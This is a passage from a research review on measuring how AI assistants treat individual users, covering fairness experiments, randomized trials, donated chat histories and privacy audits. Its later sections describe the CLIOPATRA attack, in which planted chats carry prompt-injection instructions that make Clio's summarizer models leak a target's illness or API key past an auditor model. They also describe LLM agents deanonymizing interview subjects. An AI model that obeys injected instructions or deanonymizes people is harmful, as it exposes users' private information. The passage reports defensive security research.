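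### New and long-standing users

Studies can compare groups of users less intrusively by attaching a single fact about the account, such as when the user signed up, to each conversation. The software then doesn't need to build a history of what anyone has said. This method cannot show how much users within a group differ.

Chatterji and colleagues used sign-up dates to find out why the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. The share rose within every group of users who had signed up around the same time, and this accounted for most of the increase. Newer groups also sent a higher share of these messages than older groups. Without sign-up dates, the researchers could not have separated the change within groups from the effect of newer users joining.

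This result describes the mix of requests rather than how ChatGPT responds. But the sample, with up to six messages from each of about 130,000 people, would also suit a study of per-user divergence. According to the formula of Kania and colleagues, six independent observations from each of that many users would be enough to detect a spread of about two percentage points, up to a constant factor. Messages from the same conversation are not independent, so the smallest detectable spread would be somewhat larger. Researchers would also need a label for the assistant's conduct, such as whether it agreed with the user.

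Even a sample this large may miss part of the tail. Chatterji and colleagues excluded minors, deleted conversations, banned accounts and people who had opted out of OpenAI training on their messages. These exclusions are reasonable on privacy and consent grounds, but users may be especially likely to delete disturbing conversations.

The study's topic categories are also too broad to identify comparable requests. A separate study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), applied them to conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In that study, "Practical Guidance" included questions about both symptoms and religious practice, so users could still look different within one category because they make different kinds of requests.

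*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) used conversations from one week in February 2026 to test whether people who had signed up at least six months earlier had more success with Claude than newer users. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The longer-standing users' success rate was about 5 percentage points higher.

They also brought more work tasks and fewer personal questions. Anthropic therefore compared the two groups only within the same narrow type of request, such as financial analysis of particular companies, and averaged the differences. The gap fell to about 3 points. When Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country and whether the use was for work, study or personal reasons, the gap rose to about 4 points.

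This comes much closer to comparing similar requests than a simple average does, but the remaining gap may have little to do with how Claude treats people. Experienced users may write clearer instructions, and older accounts may give Claude more memory to draw on. Claude also judged the results, and it may have rated conversations as more successful when users wrote in a more practised way.

Long-standing users may have a higher success rate because less successful users left. Suppose Claude succeeds 80% of the time for half of all newcomers and 40% of the time for the other half, for an average of 60%. If everyone in the less successful half gives up within six months, the remaining users will have a success rate of 80%, although nobody has learned anything and Claude hasn't changed. Anthropic points out that it did not observe the people who had left, and that early adopters may have been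 more technical from the start. It expects to be able to separate these explanations from learning as it gathers more data over time.

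## Experiments and volunteer studies that separate the assistant's part from the user's

Labels from ordinary use describe what a user and an assistant did together, but often don't show which of them caused it. Experiments can separate the two by changing one side at a time. Researchers can run the same request with different information about the user, and any systematic difference in the answers then comes from how the assistant uses that information. They can also randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant, so that any systematic difference between the groups comes from the version. When volunteers share their chat histories, researchers can't control either side, but they can observe both over months of normal use.

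### The same request under two names

An early large study of the first kind, OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel et al., 2024), tested whether ChatGPT answers the same request differently depending on the user's first name. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, for example because it was stored in memory.

The study used about 1.1 million English requests that subscribers had sent in late 2023 and early 2024, after software had removed identifying details. ChatGPT wrote new answers to each request as if the user had one of four random names, two typical of women and two typical of men, which gave four female-male pairs to compare. The model received the name either as a stored memory or as a custom instruction such as "My name is Ashley". Another 320 names allowed comparisons by race. Eloundou and colleagues used only the first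 message of each chat, because a different first answer might have led the user to write a different second message.

GPT-4o was then given the request and both answers, without the names, to classify whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, which answer would go to the woman and which to the man. An earlier version of the prompt revealed which group had received which answer, and GPT-4o labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often gave the same label when the researchers swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced this problem.

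The researchers worked from totals and short descriptions, such as "uses simpler language", which they reviewed before publication. The example chats that people read came from public collections.

A pair of answers can also look like a stereotype by chance. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can refer to early childhood education or to electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT chose each meaning half of the time for everyone, a quarter of pairs would have education for the woman and engineering for the man, and another quarter would have the opposite. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. If women get the education answer with probability p and men with probability q, the result is

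p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

which is simply the difference between the two groups' rates. It is zero when the name has no effect, however much the answers vary.

### What changed with the name

In a random sample of chats, this difference was below 0.1% for the newer models. Since ChatGPT knew the user's name in 15% of chats, that would be fewer than about 1 in 6,700 chats overall. Reversed stereotypes were about a tenth as common as stereotypes across tasks, so chance explains little of what GPT-4o flagged.

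Some tasks again showed larger differences than the average. Eloundou and colleagues sorted requests into 66 tasks, and requests to write a story produced harmful stereotypes most often. The rate for this task was above 2% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested, while the other models averaged below 1% on every task.

With GPT-4o mini, harmful stereotypes were also about twice as common when the user's name was in memory as when it was in custom instructions. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's system message described custom instructions as irrelevant to 99% of requests. Two users who have told ChatGPT the same thing about themselves could therefore get different answers because one wrote it in the settings and the other mentioned it in a chat.

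Training can reduce this bias. On 19 selected tasks, the final versions of four models showed 3 to 12 times less of it than versions from before reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred answers.

Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or race in accuracy, clarity or other aspects of quality, but they did find small differences in style. GPT-4o judged the answer to the female name to be simpler in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Detecting a difference this small takes thousands of pairs, so no user could notice it from their own chats.

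To check these judgements, the researchers had people from a range of backgrounds rate answers to public prompts, then compared the raters' average ratings with GPT-4o's.

| What GPT-4o judged | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 |
| Stereotypes, Asian and white names | 0.75 |
| Stereotypes, Black and white names | 0.67 |
| Stereotypes, Hispanic and white names | 0.34 |
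| More technical terminology | 0.67 |
| Simpler language | 0.48 |

The results for gender stereotypes are therefore much more reliable than those for Hispanic names or simple language. Racial stereotypes generally seemed rarer than gender stereotypes, but a model whose ratings of stereotypes differ from people's may miss some. Models from Meta and Anthropic did no better overall, although Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached a correlation of 0.69 for Hispanic names, twice that of GPT-4o.

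Changing the user's name while keeping the request the same gives strong evidence that the name caused any difference in the responses, but a name is only a small part of what ChatGPT may know about someone. People from different groups also write in different styles and about different topics, and this design holds both constant. Eloundou and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 answered less accurately when a profile described the user as having limited English or little education. The effect of a name may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of other information about a user.

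The study also compares groups of names, so if ChatGPT treated Ashley and Melissa differently, the differences would largely cancel in the average for women. To measure divergence between individuals, a researcher would need to run each request several times for each name and check whether answers vary more between names than between repeats with the same name.

### Replaying whole conversations with a new model

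By 2026, OpenAI was also using replay to test models before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. Unlike the study of names, the replay included all earlier messages from both the user and the assistant.

The main analysis drew on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. After software removed identifying details, a model checked each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study reports only rates and statistical comparisons. OpenAI can take the same measurements after release to check how accurate each forecast was.

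When the real rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least half between models, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were no better on average than assuming each rate would stay the same as with the previous model.

Williams and colleagues also missed on emotional reliance. They forecast 10.6 problematic replies per 100,000, close to the 12.6 measured for the previous model, but the rate after release was 32.1. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. This error may also have arisen because reliance can develop over several replies, while the method regenerates only one. In preliminary tests, however, simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts overall.

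Williams and colleagues found the source of their errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect replay would have reproduced the rates from real use, so any gap had to come from the test environment. A study of differences between users could include a similar check. If an assistant is unusually agreeable with someone in real use but not when the researcher replays that person's requests, the replay probably lacks something the assistant had in real use, such as a memory or a web search result.

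This study changes the model and keeps the user's side fixed, so it shows how two models differ rather than how one model responds to two people. The same software could instead keep the model fixed and change the information it is given about the user.

### Exchanging users' histories

Jain and colleagues did this on a small scale when they added the conversations or memory profiles of 38 students to requests for advice. To measure how much users differ from one another, rather than the average effect of having a profile, a researcher could take one request from each student and run it with every student's profile. This gives 38 × 38 = 1,444 combinations of request i and profile j, and the rate of agreement in each is

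rate(i, j) = average + request(i) + profile(j) + combination(i, j)

The request term measures differences in request mix. The profile term measures per-user divergence most directly, because every profile is paired with the same requests. The combination term covers cases where a profile matters only for certain requests. For example, a memory about someone's bakery might change the feedback on a business plan but not the answer to a question about French verbs. Running each combination of profile and request several times would separate this term from random variation.

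In ordinary use, each student's requests come only with that student's own profile. One request per student therefore gives a researcher 38 of the 1,444 combinations of request and profile, and in those the researcher cannot separate the effect of the request from the effect of the profile. More users would only add more combinations of the same kind, which is the main reason researchers can separate the two effects with replay but not with even a very large sample of conversations.

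Replaying requests raises a privacy problem, though, because it needs the actual text of the requests and profiles, whereas OpenAI's study of emotional use kept only labels. When profiles are exchanged, software also uses one person's private information to answer another person's request, and traces of that information may appear in the answer. Nobody has to read these answers if only labels leave the system, but the simplest solution is to study people who have agreed to take part.

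### Assigning people to different versions of ChatGPT

Replay shows what the assistant does with information about a user, but not how the user reacts. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that studied users' reactions, as part of the joint project between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the trial and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

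The trial had nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a voice with a neutral manner or a voice with a more engaging one) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever participants liked). The main outcomes were loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. According to OpenAI, the researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

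In Anthropic's pilot, it was unclear whether Claude's warmth caused the cheerful users' mood or responded to it. Random assignment solves this problem by making cheerful and gloomy people about equally likely to get the engaging voice, so a later difference in mood between the groups would have to come from the voice or from chance.

Fang and colleagues found that ChatGPT and the participants behaved differently depending on the assigned condition. However, the conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes, which measured how people felt after a month.

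This is useful evidence against a large average effect. If the groups were equal in size, about 327 participants used each way of communicating. A simple comparison of two groups this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. The study could easily miss smaller effects, although adjusting for each person's starting score makes them easier to detect.

The trial provides less evidence about a sensitive minority. If the engaging voice raised emotional dependence by 0.3 standard deviations in half of its users and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, the average effect would be zero. The scores would be only about 4% more spread out than in the other groups, and with 327 people per group, chance alone typically produces differences in spread of more than 5%.

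Dropout is a more basic concern, because about 61% of the people recruited did not finish. The comparison is still fair if they left before learning their condition or for reasons unrelated to it, but not if one version drove certain people away. For instance, if 30% of each group were lonely at the start and half of the lonely people in the neutral voice group left out of boredom, only about 18% of those remaining in that group would be lonely. The engaging voice group would then look lonelier even if the voice had no effect.

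The design could also help measure per-user divergence, because it assigns part of the request mix. Participants in the same condition communicated in the same way and, in most conditions, talked about the same broad kind of topic. If ChatGPT still used pet names much more often with some of them, the likely causes would be what those people wrote and what ChatGPT remembered about them. With about 109 people per condition and 300 messages per person, researchers could estimate how much users differ within each condition, which would be more relevant here than the condition averages.

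*When Chatbots Accommodate*, a 2026 analysis of how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable people, uses data from a study with an even simpler design. It reports that 110 participants talked once a week for four weeks to the same chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1, remembered earlier sessions and had only minimal instructions. Since nobody could change the chatbot's settings, differences in its behaviour must have come from the participants' own words, its memory of them or chance. But the participants still chose what to say, so the study would need replay to separate the effects of their current messages from those of the chatbot's memory.

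### Time spent with the chatbot

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, regardless of condition. The researchers randomised the conditions but not the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used ChatGPT more.

The second explanation alone can produce a strong correlation. Suppose ChatGPT has no effect, and half of the participants have a bad month for other reasons. If 60% of those participants become heavy users, but only 20% of the rest do, then 75% of heavy users will have had a bad month, compared with 33% of light users.

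Adjusting for people's loneliness at the start would not fully solve the problem, because the bad month may have begun after the first survey. A trial could instead assign the amount of use, for example by giving some participants a daily limit, and then compare everyone assigned the limit with everyone else. Asking people to use a chatbot more than they want would raise ethical questions if heavy use is suspected to be harmful.

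The correlation is also weak evidence that ChatGPT responds differently to heavy users. ChatGPT could respond to everyone the same way and still affect someone who talks to it for an hour a day more than someone who does so for five minutes.

### Complete histories from volunteers

Trials are short, and participants use the assistant partly because someone asked them to. Donated histories show months or years of ordinary use. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on studying people's use of AI over time, points out that logs from real use are much more realistic than controlled experiments but are not designed to show cause and effect.

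European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, which researchers can then ask them to donate. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people this way. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns and lasted an average of 16.6 hours from start to finish, compared with 1.7 and 2.6 turns and less than half an hour in two other datasets. A few very long conversations raise these averages, but those are the conversations researchers need to study lasting relationships with an assistant.

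*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used the same collection to study ChatGPT's memory. The files contain each message and answer, the time, and the model that wrote the answer, and they make it possible to identify entries that ChatGPT saved to memory. A researcher could therefore compare similar requests from before and after ChatGPT saved an entry, and check that the model had not changed in between. For example, someone might have asked for feedback on one bakery plan in March and another in June, and received a warmer answer in June. The file would show whether ChatGPT had saved a memory about the bakery between the two requests. The second answer might still be warmer because the second plan was better, but the researcher can read both plans.

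None of this is possible with Clio's clusters or OpenAI's yes-or-no labels. Researchers can also use volunteers' exact words to correct the labels. If a classifier keeps labelling one person's dry humour as hostility, someone who reads the chats will soon notice.

The largest of these collections has far more conversations per person than the company samples described earlier. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy, has 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, or about 162 each, going back to each person's first use of ChatGPT. According to the formula of Kania and colleagues, researchers could use such a collection to detect about as small a spread between users as they could with two conversations each from 8 million people. This comparison shows how much long records help, even though it assumes that conversations are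 independent and that everyone has the same number, and neither is true here. For example, about a tenth of the donors had sent ten messages or fewer, and the study excluded them.

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) follows 36 US undergraduates through a full year of ChatGPT use. The group is too small to show how common any pattern is, but researchers can trace how each student's way of asking and ChatGPT's way of answering developed. Although the students had consented, the protocol required software to anonymise the chats before any researcher saw them, and the study could report only aggregate results.

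Removing names from a chat history provides at most weak anonymity. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) uses the histories of 1,057 donors to study which private traits can be inferred after names are removed. The long histories that let researchers separate the assistant's part from the user's also contain years of clues about who the user is.

Donated conversations may also lack the settings that shaped them. *When Chatbots Accommodate* analyses transcripts that users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI donated, but these do not record how a user or the platform had configured the character. A jealous reply might be the chatbot's default behaviour, which would be a fault in the product, or it might be the result of a user asking for a jealous partner. This is a serious gap for a study of per-user divergence, which needs to distinguish the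 two.

Combining donated histories with replay would address some of these problems. With a donor's permission, a researcher could take a real request from June and run it with the assistant's memory from March, with its memory from June, and with no memory. The requests and memories would be real, and the researcher would control which memory the model received. However, the researcher would have to use a model available today, which may differ from the one that gave the original answer.

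### Who volunteers, and what they leave out

People who donate their chats may differ from those who don't in ways that affect the results, and samples can shrink quickly. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), which links ChatGPT histories to records of paid online research tasks, started from an earlier study of 2,884 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. All of them had taken part in more than ten online studies and used ChatGPT at least once a week. Of these, 767 donated their ChatGPT history, and the follow-up obtained 425 histories, equal to about 15% of the original 2,884 people.

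Without assumptions about the people who drop out, we can infer little about them from the donors' results. If ChatGPT were unusually sycophantic with 10% of the 767 donors, the share among all 2,884 people could be anywhere from 2.7%, if it treated none of the others this way, to 76%, if it treated all of them this way. Recruiting ten times as many people would not narrow this range if the same proportion donated.

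The true bias is probably much smaller than these limits allow, and researchers can correct for some of it. If young men are overrepresented among donors, for example, they can give each one less weight. But this works only for characteristics researchers recorded, and the study of 36 undergraduates collected no demographic information. Weighting also cannot correct for reluctance that depends on the chats themselves. Someone who talks to ChatGPT as a romantic partner may refuse to share those conversations for any payment, while another person of the same age, sex and country willingly donates a year of chats about spreadsheet formulas.

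If the heavily flattered tenth of users in world B were half as likely to donate as everyone else, they would make up 5.3% of donors, and the average rate of flattery would fall from 10% to 7.6%. If they were twice as likely to donate, perhaps because they are enthusiastic about the assistant, they would make up 18% of donors, and the average would rise to 14%. The data would look equally plausible in both cases.

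Volunteers may also select what they share. The companion app users in *When Chatbots Accommodate* chose which transcripts to donate, and the paper names this as a source of bias. The researchers kept 145 of the 553 donated transcripts after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. The 47 from Replika had a median of 30 turns but an average of 564, so an analysis that counted every turn equally would mostly describe a few people. Donors have less choice over what they share in a complete export, although they can delete conversations before requesting it.

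Even a random sample of volunteers would contain few extreme cases. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week. A random sample of 1,252 users would include about two such people on average, with a 15% chance of including none. In a sample of 300, the chance of including none would be 64%. Donated histories are therefore useful for explaining how an assistant comes to treat someone differently, but less suited to estimating how many people this happens to.

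A company could find more of these people by using its account-level labels to decide whom to invite. If it explained why it had chosen them, the invitation would reveal that its software had classified them as, for example, emotionally dependent. If it didn't, they would agree to take part without knowing something they might consider important. The follow-up in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* involved a milder version of this choice. Its invitation did not mention that recipients were selected because of their earlier donation, and its consent form did not specifically mention linking the new data to the donated ChatGPT histories.

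## Attempts to recover private information from aggregate results

A company can safely publish cluster descriptions and percentages only if nobody can trace them back to a particular person. By 2026, researchers had tested this by planting conversations in a copy of Clio and by searching for individuals in clusters that Anthropic was preparing to publish. Other researchers had shown how easily language models can identify the person behind an anonymised text, which matters for any study that follows the same users over time.

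### How planted conversations can expose a real one

Annamalai and colleagues describe an attack called CLIOPATRA in a paper accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2026. The attacker wants to learn one fact about a particular person. In the main test, that fact is an illness mentioned in the person's chat with an AI assistant. The attacker already knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from a friend or an online post. The attacker also knows which models Clio uses, the minimum cluster size and a list of illnesses the person might have. The attacker can open accounts, send chats and read the published cluster descriptions, but never sees the person's conversation.

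The attacker sends chats that resemble the one they expect the person had. If the chats are similar enough, Clio puts the person's chat in the same cluster. The planted chats also contain instructions aimed at the models that write Clio's summaries and descriptions, a technique called prompt injection. If the models follow these instructions, the published description will mention the person's illness.

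A minimum cluster size normally protects people by grouping each person's data with data from many others, but in the CLIOPATRA attack, the attacker supplies the other data. In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Ted describes CLIOPATRA as a clever new version of an attack that specialists have known about for decades, and notes that the original analysis of Clio's privacy missed it.

### Results on a copy of Clio

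Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They ran it on 1,000 WildChat conversations plus one target chat, and repeated this for 100 targets. A language model had written the target chats from synthetic patient records. As a baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed each patient's illness from the age, gender and symptom alone, and was right 22% of the time.

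In one version of the attack, the attacker always answers, using this guess if the descriptions reveal nothing. In a more cautious version, the attacker answers only when a description reveals an illness. Precision is the share of those answers that are correct.

| Models used in the copy of Clio | Correct when always answering | Cases answered by the cautious attacker | Precision of the cautious attacker |
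|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA 3 | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from a version of Clio that runs on Qwen, a family of open models. The figure is much lower when Clio runs on Claude, possibly because Anthropic designed Clio's prompts for Claude.

Always answering raised the success rate with Claude from 22% to only 34%, but the cautious attacker knows which answers to trust. All 17 answers it trusted were correct, while the baseline got about 4 of the same 17 cases right. With only 17 cases, the true precision could be as low as about 84%, at 95% confidence.

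Private details leak into the summaries before the attacker does anything. Claude's summaries mentioned the illness in 49% of the target chats and the age in 22%, although Claude was prompted to leave out identifying information. Tamkin and colleagues had found private information in only about 1.5% of summaries, but they used a model to judge whether the text could identify someone. An illness alone rarely identifies anyone, but it is revealing to a reader who already knows whose chat it came from.

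Clio's privacy auditor fails for the same reason. Annamalai and colleagues left it out of the main runs and tested it separately on 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted an illness. The auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half the best possible score. Its explanations were that the descriptions contained no names and that many people share the same age and gender. This reasoning is sound for an ordinary reader but not for one looking for a particular person.

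Annamalai and colleagues also tried to extract API keys, the passwords that programs use to access online services, because Anthropic could object that Clio's prompts mention names, places and other proper nouns, but not illnesses. They succeeded in 56 of 100 cases with Claude, and guessing a key would have been practically impossible. However, the user in the test chats asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which may have made Clio's summaries more likely to include it.

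The tools that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have used to study their own assistants may have related weaknesses, though Annamalai and colleagues only outlined possible attacks on them. OpenAI's study of general ChatGPT use reports results only for groups of at least 100 users, and its fixed labels can't reveal details outside their categories. But someone who controlled 99 of the 100 accounts in a group, and knew how the software would label them, could subtract those accounts from the total and learn the remaining user's label.

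### Larger samples and newer models

The attack becomes much less effective as the sample grows. In this test, the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one. With Claude, the cautious attacker could answer 26% of cases in a sample of 1,000 chats, 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000. The number of clusters grew with the sample, so each cluster covered a narrower subject and the target's chat was more likely to be in a different cluster from the planted chats.

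At 100,000 chats, this leaves two people out of 100, and the attacker identified both illnesses correctly because the descriptions stated them. Two correct answers alone would be weak evidence of skill at guessing, since the baseline was right about 53% of the time and would get both right more than a quarter of the time. Anthropic's pilot used about 250,000 conversations per study, more than Annamalai and colleagues tested.

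They also tried to disguise the leak by making the description seem to be about something harmless. With Claude, the attacker could still answer 25% of cases in the small sample, and only about 15% of the descriptions contained the target's age, gender or symptoms. The disguise should make the leak harder for a human reviewer to notice, but they did not measure how often reviewers would catch it.

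The effect of newer models is largely unknown. The Claude version of the copy used Claude Haiku 3 for summaries and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for cluster descriptions, and no Claude model from 2026 was used. Newer models may be better at ignoring planted instructions. But using the more capable Sonnet 4.5 as the privacy auditor did not help, as it missed every leak in the other model families' descriptions, just as their own models had.

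### Planted strings in CanaryBench

CLIOPATRA tests what a determined attacker can extract, whereas *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tests whether cluster descriptions leak information without an attacker. Mehta generated 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics and gave each one a 60% chance of containing a "canary", such as an invented email address or phone number. Software then grouped the conversations into clusters and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Any canary that appeared word for word in a description counted as a leak.

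Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 (96%) had descriptions that leaked at least one. Only 51 of the 1,835 canaries in the conversations leaked (2.8%), because each description quoted only a few conversations. Any one person's email address was therefore unlikely to be published, even though almost every description included someone's.

Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used software to remove text that looked like an email address, phone number or postcode. No canaries leaked, but 22 of the 54 clusters disappeared. The lack of leaks is limited evidence that real users would be protected, because the filter also removed text that matched the pattern of the canaries. A real user's secret might not match any pattern, and the filter would miss a description such as "the developer from Palo Alto who posted about their startup". Because Mehta applied both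 measures at once, the result also doesn't show how much each contributed.

CanaryBench has little bearing on Clio, which uses language models to rewrite each conversation instead of quoting it. It is mainly a warning to companies that want to illustrate their clusters with real examples. Anthropic could still use the method to test Clio by adding synthetic conversations with known secrets to a run and checking whether any of the secrets appeared in the output. The API key test in *CLIOPATRA* is similar but uses planted instructions that encourage the leak.

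### The Imperial College London audit

Before Anthropic published the clusters from its 2026 pilot, it asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from them. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available on request. According to Anthropic, the team could not identify any user.

The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the description kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project and the link did not identify any of them. Besides raising the minimum number of users per cluster, Anthropic plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and to run the team's method itself before future releases.

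Anthropic had given the team a threat model, which is a document that sets out what an attacker might want, know and be able to do. An updated version lists four kinds of harm:

- linking a named person to their use of Claude
- learning something sensitive about an identifiable person
- learning something sensitive about a small group, such as one local congregation
- learning a company's secrets

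An attack can succeed without singling out one person. Anthropic considers narrowing a cluster to 20 real people much worse if the cluster is about ending a relationship than if it is about swimming.

In the threat model, the attacker has read everything Anthropic has published about Clio and the study, can search the web and has access to the best AI models. Anthropic does not regard findings about large groups as a privacy harm, however sensitive the subject. It also accepts that readers can sometimes work out a number it has withheld. For example, if 70% of a cluster's 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, the remaining one must show high frustration. Anthropic would count such an inference as a harm only if it led to one of the four outcomes above.

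The audit is good evidence that a skilled reader would struggle to find people in this particular release, but weaker evidence that nobody could. The team probably could not confirm a correct guess about a private individual, whereas a well-known software project is easy to check. The team also worked from finished clusters and planted no conversations, so its failure to identify anyone does not conflict with CLIOPATRA's results.

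### The dispute over planted conversations

Annamalai and colleagues and Anthropic agree that someone could plant conversations in Clio's input. When the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access. But in its threat model, Anthropic describes such an attack as so difficult that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward".

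Anthropic gives several reasons why private information would be hard to recover from the aggregate results. It publishes the sampling period only after a study, so an outsider planting chats would not know when to send them or what question the researchers were asking. The chats would also have to be randomly sampled from a huge number of conversations, form a cluster that met the minimum size, and pass both automated and human review. Researchers could misuse their role only through the design of the study, which Anthropic reviews and first tests on WildChat.

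Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot makes better-informed attackers possible. An outside researcher, or someone who knows one, could learn a study's design in advance and plant conversations to suit it. They say neither the threat model nor the audit covered this. The threat model does include people who plant conversations to expose someone, but only as outsiders. It covers malicious researchers separately and omits the possibility that they might also plant conversations.

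The threat model has a gap here. Anthropic began working with its partners in February 2026, and the study sampled conversations from April and May, so a partner could have known roughly what the study's questions would be while people were still having those conversations. The threat model also does not cover planted instructions. It describes the attacker's gain as influence over a few abstract labels, but in the tests the gain was a description that named an illness.

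Even an attacker with inside knowledge would need to get enough chats into the sample. In the earlier example, with 100 million conversations and a sample of 250,000, each conversation has a 1 in 400 chance of selection. The attacker could compensate by sending 400 times as many chats, or about 20,000 to get 50 into the sample. On a busier service this could mean millions, and Annamalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's reporting on misuse as evidence that malicious actors routinely operate on that scale.

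But sending more chats doesn't make the target's own conversation more likely to be sampled. If its chance of selection is 1 in 400 and the attack then works 2% of the time, as it did with 100,000 chats, the overall chance of success is 1 in 20,000. Someone with many conversations about the same illness would face a higher risk, and an attacker willing to learn anyone's secret might have better odds. Annamalai and colleagues leave attacks on many people at once to future work.

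The remaining disagreement is about what a privacy claim should cover. Anthropic compares what a realistic attack would require with what it could reveal. Annamalai and colleagues think audits should assume a stronger attacker than the most practical one today, and that Clio needs a mathematical guarantee. Ted takes a middle position, suggesting that Clio might not need such a guarantee in practice, partly because Anthropic samples conversations and was not sharing the data publicly. The criticism is that Anthropic presented the design itself as protecting privacy, without relying on these conditions. The pilot does not meet the second condition, since its clusters are public.

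Anthropic could resolve some of the dispute by creating test accounts with invented illnesses, having an independent team plant conversations around them, and running Clio with its normal sampling and review. This would show how much protection sampling and review add, without putting a real user's secrets at risk.

### Naming people from anonymised text

A cluster description usually combines many people's conversations, which makes it hard to trace to any one person. A transcript or detailed summary about one person is much easier to trace, even without a name. Much of the evidence comes from interviews that an AI tool, Anthropic Interviewer, conducted with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. Anthropic published the interviews in December 2025 after removing some identifying details.

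*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used widely available language models with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works, which in some cases was enough to identify the person interviewed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested a system on 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that it had correctly identified 9 people and wrongly identified 2. Neither study could confirm its matches with certainty because the scientists' real identities were unknown.

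To test accuracy on known identities, Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. The system correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had made their identities public, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to remain anonymous.

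Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, used synthetic interviews so that the correct answers would be known. They based 822 interviews on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, then had language models try to name them. The five best model configurations succeeded in about 47% to 48% of cases. Three models could name between 15% and 28% of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

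When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 real interviews, they found matches they considered verified for only 43 people, or 3.4%. The real interviews probably contained much less information that a model could use to identify someone than the synthetic ones did, because Wen and Li had chosen people with public web pages and built the synthetic interviews from those pages. Neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary chats with an assistant, which range from recipes to the user's employer, health and family.

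Wen and Li selected 143 of the synthetic interviews that at least one model had traced to the right person. After software masked names, places and similar details, at least one model could still identify the person in 85% of them. A job, a project and a period of time can together point to one person, even if none would alone. Clio's privacy auditor missed a similar problem when it treated age, gender and symptoms as harmless because each was common.

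Replacing identifying details with false ones reduced the models' average accuracy from 75% to 34%. This would be a poor solution for research because it changes the content researchers want to study. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced accuracy to 22%, but in 37% of the cases where they withheld the name, their searches had already found it. Someone using an open model could also leave out the instruction.

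Misidentifications can also cause harm. When the right person appeared in the search results but a model did not choose them, it usually named somebody else. If the text were about an addiction or an affair, the person wrongly named could suffer the consequences of someone else's conversation.

### Why following users over time raises the risk

A longer conversation history gives an attacker more details to combine. Suppose a service has 100 million users and each conversation reveals one detail that applies to 1% of them, independently of the others. One conversation fits a million people. If an attacker knows that two conversations come from the same person, only 10,000 people fit both. Three linked conversations narrow this to 100 people, and four to one. If the attacker didn't know that the four conversations came from the same person, each would still fit a million people.

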